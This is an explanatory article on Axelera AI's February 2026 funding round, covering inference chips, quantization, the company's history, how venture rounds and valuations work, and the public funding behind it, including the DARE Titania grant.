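# Axelera AI's $250 million funding round of February 2026

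## Inference chips, Axelera and how start-ups are funded

On 24 February 2026 Axelera AI, a Dutch company that designs chips for running trained AI models, announced that it had raised more than $250 million. The venture capital firm Innovation Industries led the investment, and the American asset manager BlackRock was among the new backers. The company said this brought the total it had raised since July 2021 to more than $450 million in equity, grants and venture debt.

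### Training, inference and the edge

These models are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as the label "forklift", through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers a network multiplies by are called its weights. In training, developers run many examples through the network while a program adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. In inference, the trained model computes an output for a new input, and the weights stay fixed. Developers may train a model once and then run it millions of times a day.

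Most inference runs in large data centres on graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly from the American company Nvidia, according to Sifted's *AI chip startup Axelera AI raises $250m to take on Nvidia* (2026). The alternative is to compute at the edge, on or near the device that produces the data. Verve Ventures, an investor in Axelera, gives the examples of a robot that sorts packages and a camera that reports a break-in. Neither can wait long for an answer from a distant server, and sending raw video there takes energy and exposes the footage to theft. But a camera or a robot has little power to spare. Axelera's first chip, Metis, usually draws about 10 watts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Edge AI chip startup Axelera AI raises $250M+ funding round* (2026), while a large data-centre GPU draws several hundred.

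A specialised chip can do the same inference on less energy than a GPU mainly because it can move less data. *The Landscape of Compute-near-memory and Compute-in-memory* (Khan, de Lima and colleagues, 2024) puts the energy for moving data between a processor and separate memory chips at roughly 10 to 100 times that of the calculation itself. A GPU has to run many kinds of program, so it uses part of the chip for fetching instructions, scheduling tasks and high-precision arithmetic. A chip that runs only neural networks can leave out much of that circuitry and store the weights beside the arithmetic circuits, as Axelera's does. The energy ratio alone doesn't determine how much a particular chip saves, because a model too big for the chip's own memory still has to be loaded from outside, piece by piece.

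Specialised chips are less flexible, because networks differ in the operations they use, and circuits that suit one family may run another slowly or not at all. Evangelos Eleftheriou, Axelera's chief technology officer, told Verve Ventures that the company had optimised its hardware for computer vision, and that the next generation would support vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Chips can also turn out to run networks their designers did not plan for. His co-founder Fabrizio Del Maffeo told Verve Ventures in 2025 that Metis could also run small language models, though Axelera designed it before such models took off.

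A chip also needs software that translates each model into steps the chip can carry out. Khan and colleagues thought the lack of such software was perhaps the main obstacle for chips that compute in or near memory. Nvidia has a lot of this software, and Del Maffeo conceded in the same 2025 interview that this is why no company can compete with Nvidia at the high end of the data-centre market.

### TOPS, INT8 and quantization

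Chip makers advertise speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, where an operation is usually one multiplication or one addition. The figure is normally a theoretical peak, calculated by multiplying the number of arithmetic circuits by the operations each can do per clock tick and the number of ticks per second. Real models run below this peak because circuits often sit idle waiting for data. The figure also depends on the number format. Converge Digest's *Axelera launches Europa AIPU with 629 TOPS* gives the speed of Axelera's second chip, Europa, at INT8 (8-bit integer) precision. Many chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a maker may advertise a higher figure for the same chip by quoting its peak for a 4-bit format.

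INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits, which allows 256 values, from −128 to 127. Developers usually train models with 16-bit or 32-bit decimals. Converting those to a shorter format is called quantization, and the simplest version divides each number and rounds the result.

Suppose a network has a weight of 0.37, in a layer whose weights all lie between −1 and 1. An engineer chooses a scale factor of 1/127, so that a weight of 1 becomes 127. Dividing 0.37 by the scale factor gives 46.99, and the chip stores 47. Multiplying 47 by 1/127 gives back 0.3701, an error of about one part in 5,000. The stored weight takes up a quarter of the space of a 32-bit decimal, and multiplying whole numbers needs smaller circuits and less energy than multiplying decimals.

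INT4 has only 16 values, from −8 to 7. The scale factor becomes 1/7, so 0.37 is stored as 3 and recovered as 0.43, which is 16% too high. Eight bits can also produce errors. If a single weight in the layer is as large as 10, the scale factor has to increase to 10/127, and 0.37 is recovered as 0.39. In a network with millions of weights, many of these errors cancel out but some do not, so engineers have to test the quantized model on real data to find out how much accuracy it has lost.

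### Where the company came from

Axelera began inside Bitfury, a group that runs infrastructure for the cryptocurrency bitcoin and designs its own chips for it. Bitfury incubated the business from 2019 under the name Bitfury AI, according to the launch announcement published by the investor Innovation Industries, *Dutch AI semiconductor startup Axelera AI launches with $12 million seed round*. In early 2020 the team joined forces with imec, a nanoelectronics research centre in Leuven, Belgium, with more than 5,000 staff. The version of the announcement published by imec, *Dutch AI Semiconductor Startup Axelera AI Launches With $12 Million Seed Round*, credits the incubation to Bitfury and imec together.

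The timeline on Axelera AI's *Our story* dates the start of Bitfury's AI division to August 2014, with Del Maffeo already in charge, but the 2019 date fits his career better. According to a September 2022 profile by imec, he launched a programme with Intel in 2018 as head of the European arm of AAEON, an industrial computer maker in the ASUS group, before he moved to Bitfury.

Del Maffeo, the chief executive, is a telecommunications engineer who spent much of his earlier career selling and managing industrial computers. Eleftheriou worked at IBM Research in Zurich for more than 35 years, first on data storage and later on computing inside memory, according to the European Patent Office's *Evangelos Eleftheriou and team*. He told Verve Ventures that Luca Benini, a professor at ETH Zurich, introduced the two men, and that the original plan was for Eleftheriou to join Bitfury and build up its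 AI unit. The pandemic disrupted Bitfury's plans. Del Maffeo then proposed that they found their own company, with Bitfury as a possible investor.

Axelera AI says that at the end of June 2021 the Bitfury team merged with Eleftheriou's group from IBM and with engineers from ETH Zurich, imec, Qualcomm and Google. The company incorporated in July and set up its headquarters in Eindhoven. In September it announced a first investment of $12 million, led by Bitfury.

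Imec did more than advise Axelera. Del Maffeo told imec's interviewer that the institute was a shareholder, technology partner and service provider, and that its validation of the technology had counted for a lot with investors. That validation is useful because imec understands chips, but it was not independent, since imec owned part of the company and sold it design and testing services.

Axelera has named three generations of chips. Metis, the first, is a low-power chip mainly for computer vision in devices. Europa, the second, is also designed for generative AI on a customer's own servers. Axelera launched it commercially on 15 September 2026, as Peddie reported in *Axelera brings Europa into enterprise inference* (2026). Titania, which Axelera plans for 2028, is a chiplet for supercomputers and data centres. A chiplet is a small piece of silicon that goes into one package with others.

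### Rounds, valuations and kinds of money

A young company with few sales depends on outside money, which it usually raises in stages called funding rounds. According to the British Business Bank's *What is venture debt?*, a round typically pays for 12 to 24 months of operations and should carry the company to a milestone, such as a working prototype, that justifies the next round at a higher price. A company that uses up £0.5 million of cash a month and needs a year to reach its milestone would raise about £6 million. Raising money in stages limits what investors can lose if the company never reaches the milestone, and it lets founders sell fewer shares while their price is low. The first round is usually called the seed round, and later ones are called Series A, B, C and so on. Axelera calls its February 2026 round a Series C.

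A funding round normally has a lead investor, who puts in the largest share, proposes the terms and coordinates the others, as The Open University's *The Role of the Lead Investor* describes for Series A rounds. Relying on one lead investor makes a round fragile. Del Maffeo confirmed to Verve Ventures that a lead investor had once pulled out the night before signing.

The terms include a valuation, which is a price for the whole company. *Chips Finance Lab Masterclass* (2024), from the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, gives an example. A company worth €40 million before the round raises €10 million, so it is worth €50 million afterwards, and the new investors own 10/50, or 20%. A founder who held half the company before the round now holds 40%. Axelera did not give a valuation in its February announcement, so an outsider cannot work out from it what share the new investors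 bought.

Equity is money that investors pay for shares. They get nothing back unless the company pays dividends or somebody buys the shares, which in a start-up usually means waiting for a takeover or a stock market listing. A grant is money for a stated purpose, usually from a public body, which takes no shares and expects no repayment if the company does the work. Axelera's largest known grant is up to €61.6 million from the EU for Titania.

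Venture debt is a loan to a company that already has venture investors. An ordinary bank wants steady cash flow or property it can seize, and a chip start-up has neither. *Financing Europe's digital transformation* (2018), an EIB study with the European Commission, found that commercial loans were generally not available to semiconductor companies in their early and growth stages. A venture lender looks instead at how much equity the company has raised and whether it can raise more. The loan often gives the company more time. In the British Business Bank's example, borrowing £3 million on top of a funding round would keep the firm going for another six months if its product ran late.

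Chips sometimes launch later than planned. In February 2026 Axelera planned to launch its Europa chip before June, according to Reuters' *European AI chip startup Axelera raises additional $250 million* (2026), but the launch came in September.

A single total for equity, grants and debt therefore combines money raised on different terms. The company sold shares to raise the equity, can spend the grants only on the agreed work, and must repay the debt with interest.

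### Why a chip designer needs capital before it has sales

Axelera is a fabless company, which means it designs chips and pays contract manufacturers, called foundries, to make them. It uses TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. Fabless firms earn about half of the world's chip revenue, but Europe's share of fabless revenue is under 1%, according to the European Commission's call for proposals, *Strengthening the fabless Start-up and SME ecosystem in Europe (CSA)* (CORDIS). Not having a factory saves a lot of money, because making silicon wafers takes nearly two-thirds of the industry's capital spending, according to the OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain*.

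The company still has to pay its other costs before it has sales. It must pay engineers and buy specialised design software and licences for ready-made circuit blocks, such as those that connect a chip to memory. The engineers check the design in simulation, then send it to the foundry for a first batch, a step known as tape-out. If the design still has a serious mistake at that point, the company has to pay for another batch. It must also write the software needed to use the chip, and order wafers well before customers pay for finished products. Customers then run trials, often for months, before they order in quantity.

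Axelera took years to bring its first product to market, though that was quick for the industry. It taped out a small test chip in December 2021, according to imec. Del Maffeo told Vels (2026), in *We are here to stay*, that the first product reached customers in 18 months. Axelera's published dates fit that figure only loosely. The company presented Metis and opened an early-access programme 17 months after incorporation, and announced the first shipments after 26 months. Del Maffeo dated the launch of Metis to November 2024 and the full software to February 2025, more than three and a half years after the company began. Over roughly the same period, the staff grew from just over 20 people to nearly 200.

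Estimates of chip design costs vary widely. The consultancy International Business Strategies put the cost of designing a fairly large chip on a very advanced 2-nanometre manufacturing process at $725 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Software made up about $314 million of that and verification, the checking of the design, about $154 million. Analysts at SemiAnalysis think widely quoted estimates of design costs are far too high. They say they have worked with several start-ups that each produced a chip on TSMC's older 7-nanometre process for $50 million to $75 million, including software, design and tape-out. Neither figure is for an Axelera chip, and the difference in process explains part of the gap. But even the low estimate is at least four times what Axelera raised in its seed round, and the company has been developing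 three generations of chip.

Del Maffeo gave Vels another reason for raising so much. He said large European companies hesitate to buy from a start-up because they fear it will disappear, which makes early revenue hard to find, and a big round reassures them that the supplier will survive. He has an interest in saying this, having just raised $250 million, but the worry is sensible for a manufacturer that would have to redesign its product if the chip were discontinued. He also said that this round would not be the last. In November 2026 Axelera was in talks to raise another $400 million to develop its chips and was seeking hundreds of millions of dollars in EU grants, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Dina's *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M* (2026).

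## What was announced in February 2026 and how the total adds up

In its press release of 24 February 2026, Axelera AI said it would use the new money to manufacture more chips, expand its customer support team, enlarge its network of partner companies and improve its software. Reuters reported that the extra manufacturing was for Europa. Neither account mentions designing new chips, but Del Maffeo said in a later interview with Tech Tour, titled *Fabrizio Del Maffeo*, that the round would also let the company complete its planned range of products. Axelera has not published how much it will spend on each.

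### New and returning investors

The release names ten investors, including Innovation Industries, which led the round. Innovation Industries had also backed the seed round in 2021, and by May 2023 it had become Axelera's largest investor, according to RISC-V International's *Axelera AI increases its Series A funding round to $50m* (2023).

An existing shareholder is a less reliable judge of the share price than a new investor. Both want to buy shares cheaply, but a high price also lets the existing shareholder report a higher value for the shares it already owns. The two new investors, BlackRock and SiteGround Capital, provide some check on this, but it is hard to say how much because Axelera has not disclosed the share price or how much either of them invested.

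BlackRock's participation suggests that professional investors looked at the company and found the terms acceptable, but without knowing the amount, an outsider can't tell how confident they were. Axelera described it as a sign that the financial community recognised the importance of the problem it was working on, which is a lot to infer from one investor. BlackRock manages trillions of dollars for its clients, and the money came from funds and accounts it manages, so even an investment of tens of millions would be small for it. The release includes statements from eight of the ten investors, but none from BlackRock.

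The other new investor, SiteGround Capital, is much less well known. Ivo Tzenov, the founder of the web-hosting company SiteGround, spoke for it in the release.

Seven earlier backers returned: Bitfury, the Italian fund manager CDP Venture Capital, the European Innovation Council (EIC) Fund, the Belgian state holding company SFPIM, the Dutch state investor Invest-NL, the Samsung Catalyst Fund and Verve. Their return is a good sign, since shareholders usually see more of a company's accounts and plans than outsiders do. But they also had earlier investments to protect, which could become worthless if Axelera ran out of money.

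Invest-NL's *Large funding round for AI semiconductor company Axelera AI* (2026) also names Wealthberry, an investor missing from the release's list. Several earlier shareholders, including imec and its associated venture fund, imec.xpand, appear in neither account. Early investors often have too little money to keep up with large later rounds, and they can keep their old shares without buying new ones, so their absence doesn't mean they had lost faith in the company.

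### Equity, debt and grants in one figure

Invest-NL put the round at €210 million, or about $250 million. It also published two details that Axelera left out: the round consisted of equity, debt and grants, and Invest-NL's own investment was €20 million.

Axelera did not sell $250 million worth of shares, though readers could easily have thought it did. The release calls the money an "investment" and mentions grants and debt only when giving the total since 2021. Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised Bitfury, called the deal a "$250 million Series C investment", and a Series C is normally a sale of shares. Nobody has published the split between shares, grants and debt, or said which participants bought shares and which lent.

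Invest-NL's €20 million is just under 10% of the round. The EIC Fund's contribution can only be estimated as a range. The fund supported Axelera under a programme called STEP Scale Up, according to the European Innovation Council's *Congratulations to Axelera AI, securing more than €200 million funding* (2026). The council's *First companies put forward for major investments* gives the programme's investment as €10 million to €30 million per company. Axelera was one of the first seven companies to pass the programme's evaluation, according to IO+'s *Axelera AI and Xeltis secure EU scaleup funding*, though the fund still had to examine each company before investing. If the fund invested an amount within that range in this round, the two public investors together supplied between €30 million and €50 million, or 14% to 24% of the total. The sources of the remaining €160 million or more are unknown.

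### Guesses at the valuation

Axelera published no valuation, and the circulating figures differ, mostly on whether the company is now a "unicorn", a private company worth at least $1 billion (or, in some European usage, €1 billion). The EIC Scaling Club, an EU-funded network of 120 start-ups that includes Axelera, called the round a "near-unicorn" moment. Tech Tour, the events company that coordinates the club, wrote that the round had taken Axelera into "unicorn territory".

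Startup Reporter's *Europe's EIC Scaling Club Just Produced Its First Unicorn* went further and put the valuation above €1 billion, without giving a source. The article is careless. It gives the size of the round as €250 million instead of $250 million, and it refers to a "unicorn exit", although the company had not been sold or gone public.

Dispatches Europe, a news site with its office in the same building as Axelera, noted that the company had not revealed its valuation and estimated it at $1 billion to $2 billion, based on the share of a company that investors usually buy. Axelera would be worth $1 billion if the $250 million bought 25% of it, and $2 billion if the money bought 12.5%.

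This method assumes that all the money paid for shares, which Invest-NL's statement rules out. If, for illustration, $150 million of the round was equity and the rest was loans and grants, the same percentages would give a valuation of between $600 million and $1.2 billion. Any realistic split lowers the estimate, so "near-unicorn" is at least as plausible as "unicorn", though neither label can replace the actual price.

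### Adding up the total

The total of more than $450 million is easier to check because Axelera gave running totals. The table combines the February release with a timeline in IO+'s *Bloomberg* (2025), the article from RISC-V International, and two Axelera announcements that appeared on the website of the University of Bristol, where Axelera has a laboratory: *Axelera AI raises $68 million Series B funding* and *Axelera AI Secures up to €61.6 Million Grant*.

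| Date | Funding | Amount | Total raised to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Seed round | $12 million | $12 million |
| October 2022 | Series A | $27 million | Not given |
| May 2023 | Series A extension | Not given separately | $50 million (see below) |
| June 2024 | Series B | $68 million | $120 million |
| March 2025 | EU grant for Titania | Up to €61.6 million (about $66 million) | More than $200 million |
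| February 2026 | Series C | More than $250 million | More than $450 million |

The $50 million was probably everything Axelera had raised by May 2023, including the seed round. Adding the Series B gives $118 million, close to the $120 million total that Axelera gave in 2024. RISC-V International's headline presents the $50 million as the Series A alone, but the seed, Series A and Series B rounds would then come to $130 million.

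Axelera had raised $120 million by its Series B. Adding about $66 million from the EU grant and $250 million from the February 2026 round gives about $436 million, at least $14 million less than the company's stated total.

The gap predates the February round. In March 2025 Axelera said it had raised more than $200 million, although the Series B total and the full grant come to only $186 million. Adding $250 million to $200 million gives exactly the $450 million in the new release. The company seems to have added the new round to its old total, so the missing money probably came in before March 2025.

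Loans or smaller grants might account for it. Axelera includes venture debt in its February total, but neither the Series B announcement nor the grant announcement mentions any. The Series B announcement does mention an "innovation credit" from RVO, the Dutch government's enterprise agency, but doesn't give its size or make clear whether the $120 million includes it.

Unannounced loans or grants explain the gap better than exchange rates do, because they fit the totals from both March 2025 and February 2026. IO+ converted the $68 million Series B to about €62 million, or roughly $1.10 to the euro. At that rate, the $120 million raised by 2024 was worth about €109 million. Adding the grant and Invest-NL's €210 million gives €381 million. By February 2026 the euro had risen to about $1.19, making that sum worth about $453 million, which closely matches the February total. But exchange rates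 cannot explain the March 2025 total, because the euro was then worth only about $1.07.

Axelera may also have counted some money twice, which is a more serious uncertainty. Invest-NL did not say which grants the February round included. If the Titania grant was one of them, Axelera announced the same money in both 2025 and 2026, and the round brought in less than $250 million of new funding. If the company also counted the grant twice in its overall total, the true figure would be nearer $384 million.

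There is weak evidence for an overlap. Verve Ventures wrote in 2025 that Axelera had raised over €225 million, including the grant, while Del Maffeo said €200 million in the same interview. At August 2025 exchange rates, these were about $263 million and $233 million. Adding $250 million to either gives more than $480 million, which Axelera would probably not describe as "over $450 million". An overlap of $33 million to $63 million would remove the discrepancy, and the Titania grant is large enough to account for it. But a chief executive and an investor may round figures loosely in an interview, so the discrepancy is only a reason to ask the company.

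Even if Axelera counted nothing twice, it may not have received all of the $450 million. The Titania grant is for "up to" €61.6 million, paid in stages. Axelera hasn't said whether its total includes the full grant or only the payments so far, though the jump in the total in March 2025 suggests it included the full amount. In its release, Axelera says it has "attracted" more than $450 million, which would cover money promised for later years.

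### The claim to a record

Axelera called the round the largest investment ever in an EU AI semiconductor company. Reuters called it one of the largest to date in a European AI chipmaker, and Invest-NL also wrote "one of the largest", though it had good reason to promote the round. Both were describing all of Europe, including Britain, while Axelera's claim covered only the EU. Neither named a larger European round, so their wording doesn't prove that there was one.

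Others made broader claims. Vels called it by far the largest round for a semiconductor and hardware company in the EU, without limiting the comparison to AI. The EIC Scaling Club went beyond the EU as well, calling it the largest funding round in the European semiconductor industry.

The description of an earlier record had changed in a similar way. In 2024 Axelera described its Series B as Europe's largest oversubscribed Series B round in the fabless semiconductor industry. A round is oversubscribed when investors offer more money than the company sought, so the claim did not rule out a larger round that had only met its target. A year later IO+ called it the largest Series B in Europe for a fabless semiconductor firm, omitting the word "oversubscribed".

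The comparisons below show how much the restrictions to the EU and to AI matter. These restrictions exclude Pasqal, a French quantum-computing company that does not make AI chips, and Etched, an American company that makes AI inference chips.

| Company | Business | Amount | Status | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelera, Netherlands | AI inference chips | €210 million (about $250 million), in equity, debt and grants | Announced February 2026 | Not published |
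| Pasqal, France | Quantum computing | €340 million, including a €170 million private round | Announced by March 2026 | Not given |
| Etched, United States | AI inference chips | $500 million | Reportedly raising in February 2026 | $5 billion, reportedly |

If Pasqal counts as a hardware company, its €340 million financing overtook Axelera's as the largest round for EU hardware within two weeks. Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised Pasqal, described the deal on 9 March. The comparison is less clear for equity alone, because €170 million of Pasqal's total came from a private fundraising round, and Axelera may have raised more or less than that by selling shares. Pasqal's deal does not affect Axelera's own, narrower claim, because Pasqal's machines are not AI chips.

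Sifted reported that Etched was seeking about twice as much as Axelera. In the same article, it reported that Fractile, a British inference-chip company, planned to invest £100 million over three years in its British sites. The table excludes this spending plan because it isn't a funding round, but Fractile is an example of a European AI chip company that Axelera's claim leaves out.

Axelera also had few rivals for its record. Reuters described it as one of the few companies in Europe that make specialised AI chips, and Del Maffeo told Verve Ventures in 2025 that it was the only company in continental Europe with "a real AI chip on the market". If he was right, the record is better evidence of how little money EU companies in this business had raised before than of Axelera's strength.

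A worldwide ranking is more useful for judging whether the company can keep up with its competitors. Peddie's *Axelera secures $250M* ranks it 14th among 146 AI processor companies by money raised. That puts it in the top tenth, although the leading companies have each raised more than a billion dollars.

According to Axelera's release, the edge AI chip market had also attracted more than $60 billion of venture funding in three years. Axelera's round would be about 0.4% of that. The title of the article cited for this figure refers to the AI chip market in general, so the $60 billion may include funding for makers of data-centre chips that do not compete with Metis.

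### Talks about another $400 million

Bloomberg reported the talks on 24 November 2026, nine months after the February announcement. The new round would be Axelera's largest yet and bring the total to about $850 million, according to Dina.

IO+'s *Axelera AI in talks to raise $400 million more* (2026) reported that Axelera had confirmed the talks and said investors' interest reflected its commercial growth, but the company gave no amount or date. The $400 million figure came from unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg, who also said the company was seeking more EU grants. Axelera had announced no deal by early December.

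Reports of this kind have been right about Axelera before. Bloomberg's *Samsung-Backed Chipmaker Axelera AI Looks to Raise €150 Million* (2025) cited unnamed sources who said the company was seeking more than €150 million and hoped to finish by the end of the year. A spokesperson confirmed that the company was raising money. The round came about two months later than planned and was larger, at €210 million. Some of the difference in size may come from what was counted, since the final figure included debt and grants and the earlier report referred only to "financing". The $400 million could also turn out to combine different types of funding.

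Another round of this size may be hard to raise in Europe. He told Verve Ventures that Europe needed more venture funds able to lead rounds of several hundred million euros, and told Tech Tour that European money alone would not be enough to build a world-leading company.

Axelera's return to investors after nine months doesn't necessarily mean it was running out of money. The money from a round usually lasts at least a year, but raising more takes time. Six months passed between Bloomberg's first report of the last round in August 2025 and the announcement in February 2026. If the new round took as long, it would close in May 2027, 15 months after the last one, which is a normal interval.

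Axelera also chose to spend fast and create value early, Del Maffeo told Vels, while many founders try to make their capital last as long as possible. The new money would reportedly go towards chip development, which was not among the uses announced in February. Titania is still in development, and the EU grant may cover only part of its cost.

Axelera could also be raising money early because it can get a good price. A company with cash in the bank can turn down a poor offer more easily than one with two months' money left. Axelera has not published how much cash it has or how much it spends each month, so the best public evidence of its position would be the price of the new shares. If new investors paid much more per share than those in February, that would suggest they thought the company had made progress. If they paid less, in what is known as a down round, that would suggest Axelera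 needed the money and had little choice.

### The plan for a stock-market listing

Del Maffeo wants to list the company in North America within three to five years, according to IO+'s *Axelera AI targets IPO within three to five years* (2026), which summarised his interview with the Japanese publication Gesher Times. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. He thought three years might be possible, but named no date or exchange.

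Three to five years from October 2026 is late 2029 to late 2031, which is later than he had once hoped. In 2025 he told Verve Ventures that he believed the company could reach "a successful exit by 2027", meaning a listing or a sale. He may have meant a sale that would come before a listing, but in the same interview he said that too many European start-ups sold themselves early and that Europe needed more listings. His timetable therefore seems to have slipped by at least two years. That matters to venture funds such as Innovation Industries, which first invested in 2021, because they usually have to return money to their own investors after about ten years.

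Del Maffeo also said that Axelera could be worth $100 billion to $200 billion within ten years. If it was worth between $1 billion and $2 billion in February 2026, as Dispatches Europe guessed, its value would have to grow 50-fold to 100-fold, or 48% to 58% a year for ten years, to reach even $100 billion. A few chip companies have grown that fast, but his figure is an ambition that investors cannot check against published sales.

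Early shareholders would gain less than these multiples, because Axelera will probably sell more shares before it lists. If an investor's stake shrank from 10% to 6% over several later rounds while the company's value rose 100-fold, the stake would be worth 60 times the original investment.

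## Public money and the claim of European control

Public bodies have provided or promised about a quarter of the $450 million that Axelera has attracted since 2021, counting only published amounts. The true share is higher, because several state investors have not said how much they invested.

| Public body | Kind of money | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC and participating countries | Grant for Titania, 2025 | Up to €61.6 million |
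| Invest-NL, Netherlands | Shares, 2024 and 2025 | €15 million and €20 million |
| European Innovation Council | Grant for Europa, 2024 | €2.5 million |
| European Innovation Council Fund | Investments | None; its latest programme allows €10 million to €30 million per company |
| SFPIM, Belgium | Shares | None |
| CDP Venture Capital, Italy | Shares | None |
| RVO, Netherlands | Innovation credit | None |

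If the European Innovation Council Fund invested an amount within its programme's range, the public share is about 30%. Nearly two-thirds of the disclosed funding is grants, which give the funders no vote on Axelera's decisions. The Titania grant does, however, come with strict conditions.

### The state-backed investors and their reasons

Of the public investors, Invest-NL has published the most about its investment. Its *Axelera AI* lists two share purchases, in June 2024 and December 2025. The second appears to be its part of the February round. If so, Invest-NL committed the money about two months before Axelera announced the deal.

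Both investments came from Invest-NL's Deep Tech Fund, which backs young companies in fields such as chips and quantum computing. The Dutch economics ministry and Invest-NL each contribute half of the fund, which grew to €610 million in June 2026, as DutchNews.nl (2026) reported. One of its aims is to make the Netherlands less dependent on critical technology from outside Europe. The fund had invested €221 million by then, according to Invest-NL. Axelera's €35 million is 16% of that, more than twice the average for the 14 companies the fund has backed. If Axelera failed, the fund would lose an unusually large part of its money, so Invest-NL has a strong reason to keep supporting the company.

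The European Innovation Council (EIC), which funds young technology companies for the EU, has supported Axelera under two programmes. The first, the EIC Accelerator, offered "blended finance", a grant combined with an investment, according to CORDIS's *Hardware and software platforms for inference at the edge*, an entry in the EU's database of research projects. The EIC lists the grant as €2,499,999, towards a project costing €3.58 million. The money went towards designing the Europa chip, including its AI cores, and developing its first software, according to CORDIS's *A novel hardware & software platform to revolutionise artificial intelligence*. SemiAnalysis's low estimate for developing a chip, $50 million, is more than ten times the cost of this project, so the grant probably paid for only a small part of Europa.

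The second programme, STEP Scale Up, is meant to draw private investors into funding rounds that European companies find hard to fill. The European Innovation Council reported that 34 companies applied in the first batch, independent experts interviewed 22, and seven went forward to the EIC Fund. Because those experts had no investment in Axelera, passing their review is better evidence than praise from its shareholders. But they were choosing among companies that had asked for public money under a programme meant to strengthen European technology, which is an easier test than competing for capital with chip companies worldwide.

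Svetoslava Georgieva, who chairs the fund's board, said it invested because Axelera's products would reduce AI's energy consumption and protect "data sovereignty", or control over one's own data. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *Axelera-FAST*, the EU's promotional page for the project, describes Axelera's technology as Europe's first fully homegrown AI acceleration platform and lists ending reliance on foreign chips as one aim.

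Belgium and Italy have more local aims. SFPIM describes itself as Belgium's sovereign wealth fund and says it helps to anchor strategic assets in the country, according to *SFPIM*, a profile on the business networking site b2match. The part of Axelera it could anchor there is small, as the company's Belgian unit, in Leuven, had 13.6 employees in 2024, according to Companyweb's *Information about Axelera Ai*.

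CDP Venture Capital is part of the Cassa Depositi e Prestiti (CDP) group, headed by Italy's state-controlled development bank. CDP's *Venture Capital investment for startups and SMEs* describes the group's purpose in this field as promoting innovative Italian companies. CDP Venture Capital invested in Axelera's Series A through a fund called Evoluzione, according to Squire Patton Boggs, the law firm that advised it. Axelera is Dutch but has engineers in Italy. When it announced the Titania grant on the University of Bristol website, it promised to expand its research teams in the Netherlands, Italy and Belgium. State investors from all three countries own shares in the company.

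Some of the private money also has a public purpose. In the 2024 round, Innovation Industries invested partly through a fund backed by PMT and PME, two pension funds for the Dutch metal and engineering industries, according to the announcement on the University of Bristol site. PMT and PME invest their members' savings, not taxes, so the table leaves them out.

A state investor that wants jobs, expertise or strategic autonomy may accept a lower return than a private fund would. Its decision to invest is therefore weaker evidence that Axelera will make a profit.

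### DARE and the Titania grant

The grant for Titania is larger than all other published amounts of public funding combined. It comes through DARE (Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe), which began in March 2025. EuroHPC, the partnership through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers and develop technology for them, set up the project because so many supercomputer parts come from abroad. According to CORDIS's *Digital autonomy for European supercomputers and AI*, this dependence raises costs and worsens access for European researchers.

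DARE is supposed to produce three chiplets: a general-purpose processor, an accelerator for high-precision scientific calculations, and Titania, which is for AI inference. All three use RISC-V, an open instruction set. An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out. A company needs a licence from Arm to build a processor for Arm's instruction set, while anyone may use RISC-V without paying for a licence.

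According to EuroHPC JU's *Advancing European Sovereignty in HPC with RISC-V* (2025), the Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates the project's 38 partners from 13 countries, including universities, supercomputing centres and companies. The EU is to provide up to €120 million, and the participating countries are to match it. Axelera could receive up to €61.6 million, about a quarter of the €240 million budget.

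Horizon Europe, the research programme that supplies the EU's half, normally pays participants an advance at the start. Participants then report their work and costs at set intervals and receive further payments once the funder accepts the reports. The last instalment comes after the project ends. National agencies pay the other half. For example, *DARE SGA 1*, from Austria's research funding agency (FFG), lists €461,051 of national co-financing. A partner that spends less than planned or has to stop early gets less than its maximum.

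EuroHPC can also stop work on a chip. CORDIS's *Specific Grant Agreement for the development of European Processor and Accelerators*, the call that set DARE's terms, includes a review in month 18, before any design goes to the foundry. EuroHPC is to compare each planned chip with non-EU competitors and decide whether its development should continue. DARE started on 1 March 2025, so the review was due around the end of August 2026. Neither EuroHPC nor DARE has announced a result.

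The call also required the partners to explain how they would keep all intellectual property from the project in the EU and avoid sharing the key parts with non-European organisations. This requirement could complicate a sale of Axelera to an American company, but how strictly it binds Axelera depends on the grant agreement, which is not public.

The partners spent the first six months mostly on preparation. By August 2025 they had chosen a 4-nanometre process at TSMC and specified the three chiplets, according to CORDIS's *Digital Autonomy for RISC-V in Europe (Specific Grant Agreement 1)*. In March 2026 Del Maffeo said the project was on track, as Ward-Foxton reported in *Axelera Raises $250M in Largest EU Semi Round Ever* (2026). The partners were then still working out how the chips and their software would fit together.

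A month later Codasip, the Munich company in charge of DARE's general-purpose processor, announced that it was changing strategy and selling parts of its business to an American chip company. *EU DARE Project Is Scrambling to Replace Codasip* (Valerio, 2026) reported that the project was exploring alternatives. DARE (2026) played this down and said all activities were continuing as planned. Codasip's change of strategy need not stop Titania, which could in principle work beside another processor, but it does threaten the larger aim of a supercomputer built around European RISC-V chips.

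Axelera unveiled Titania's architecture in November 2026, according to DARE. An architecture is a plan for a chip, made before manufacturing and testing. Axelera plans to start production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Peddie's *Europe builds its own AI server* (2026), which would fit its older target of putting the chip into use in 2028. In official records, EuroHPC JU lists DARE's end date as February 2030, but FFG lists it as February 2028. The earlier date would leave little time between the start of production and the project's end.

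### IPCEI and the request for hundreds of millions

EU law restricts the subsidies governments can give to individual companies, because subsidies can distort competition between member states. An Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI) is an exception. Several member states plan a joint programme, and the European Commission decides whether the benefits to Europe justify the aid. Each state then pays for its own companies' projects.

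According to Dina, the hundreds of millions of dollars that Axelera is reportedly seeking would come through this route. Dina calls the money EU grants, but IPCEI funding comes mainly from national budgets, presumably the Dutch one in Axelera's case.

The Netherlands has taken part in such a project before, as one of 14 states behind the European Commission's *Important Project of Common European Interest on Microelectronics/Communication Technologies (IPCEI ME/CT)*. Those states planned to give up to €8.1 billion to 56 companies, according to IEU Monitoring. That averages about €145 million per company, and Axelera's request is large by comparison.

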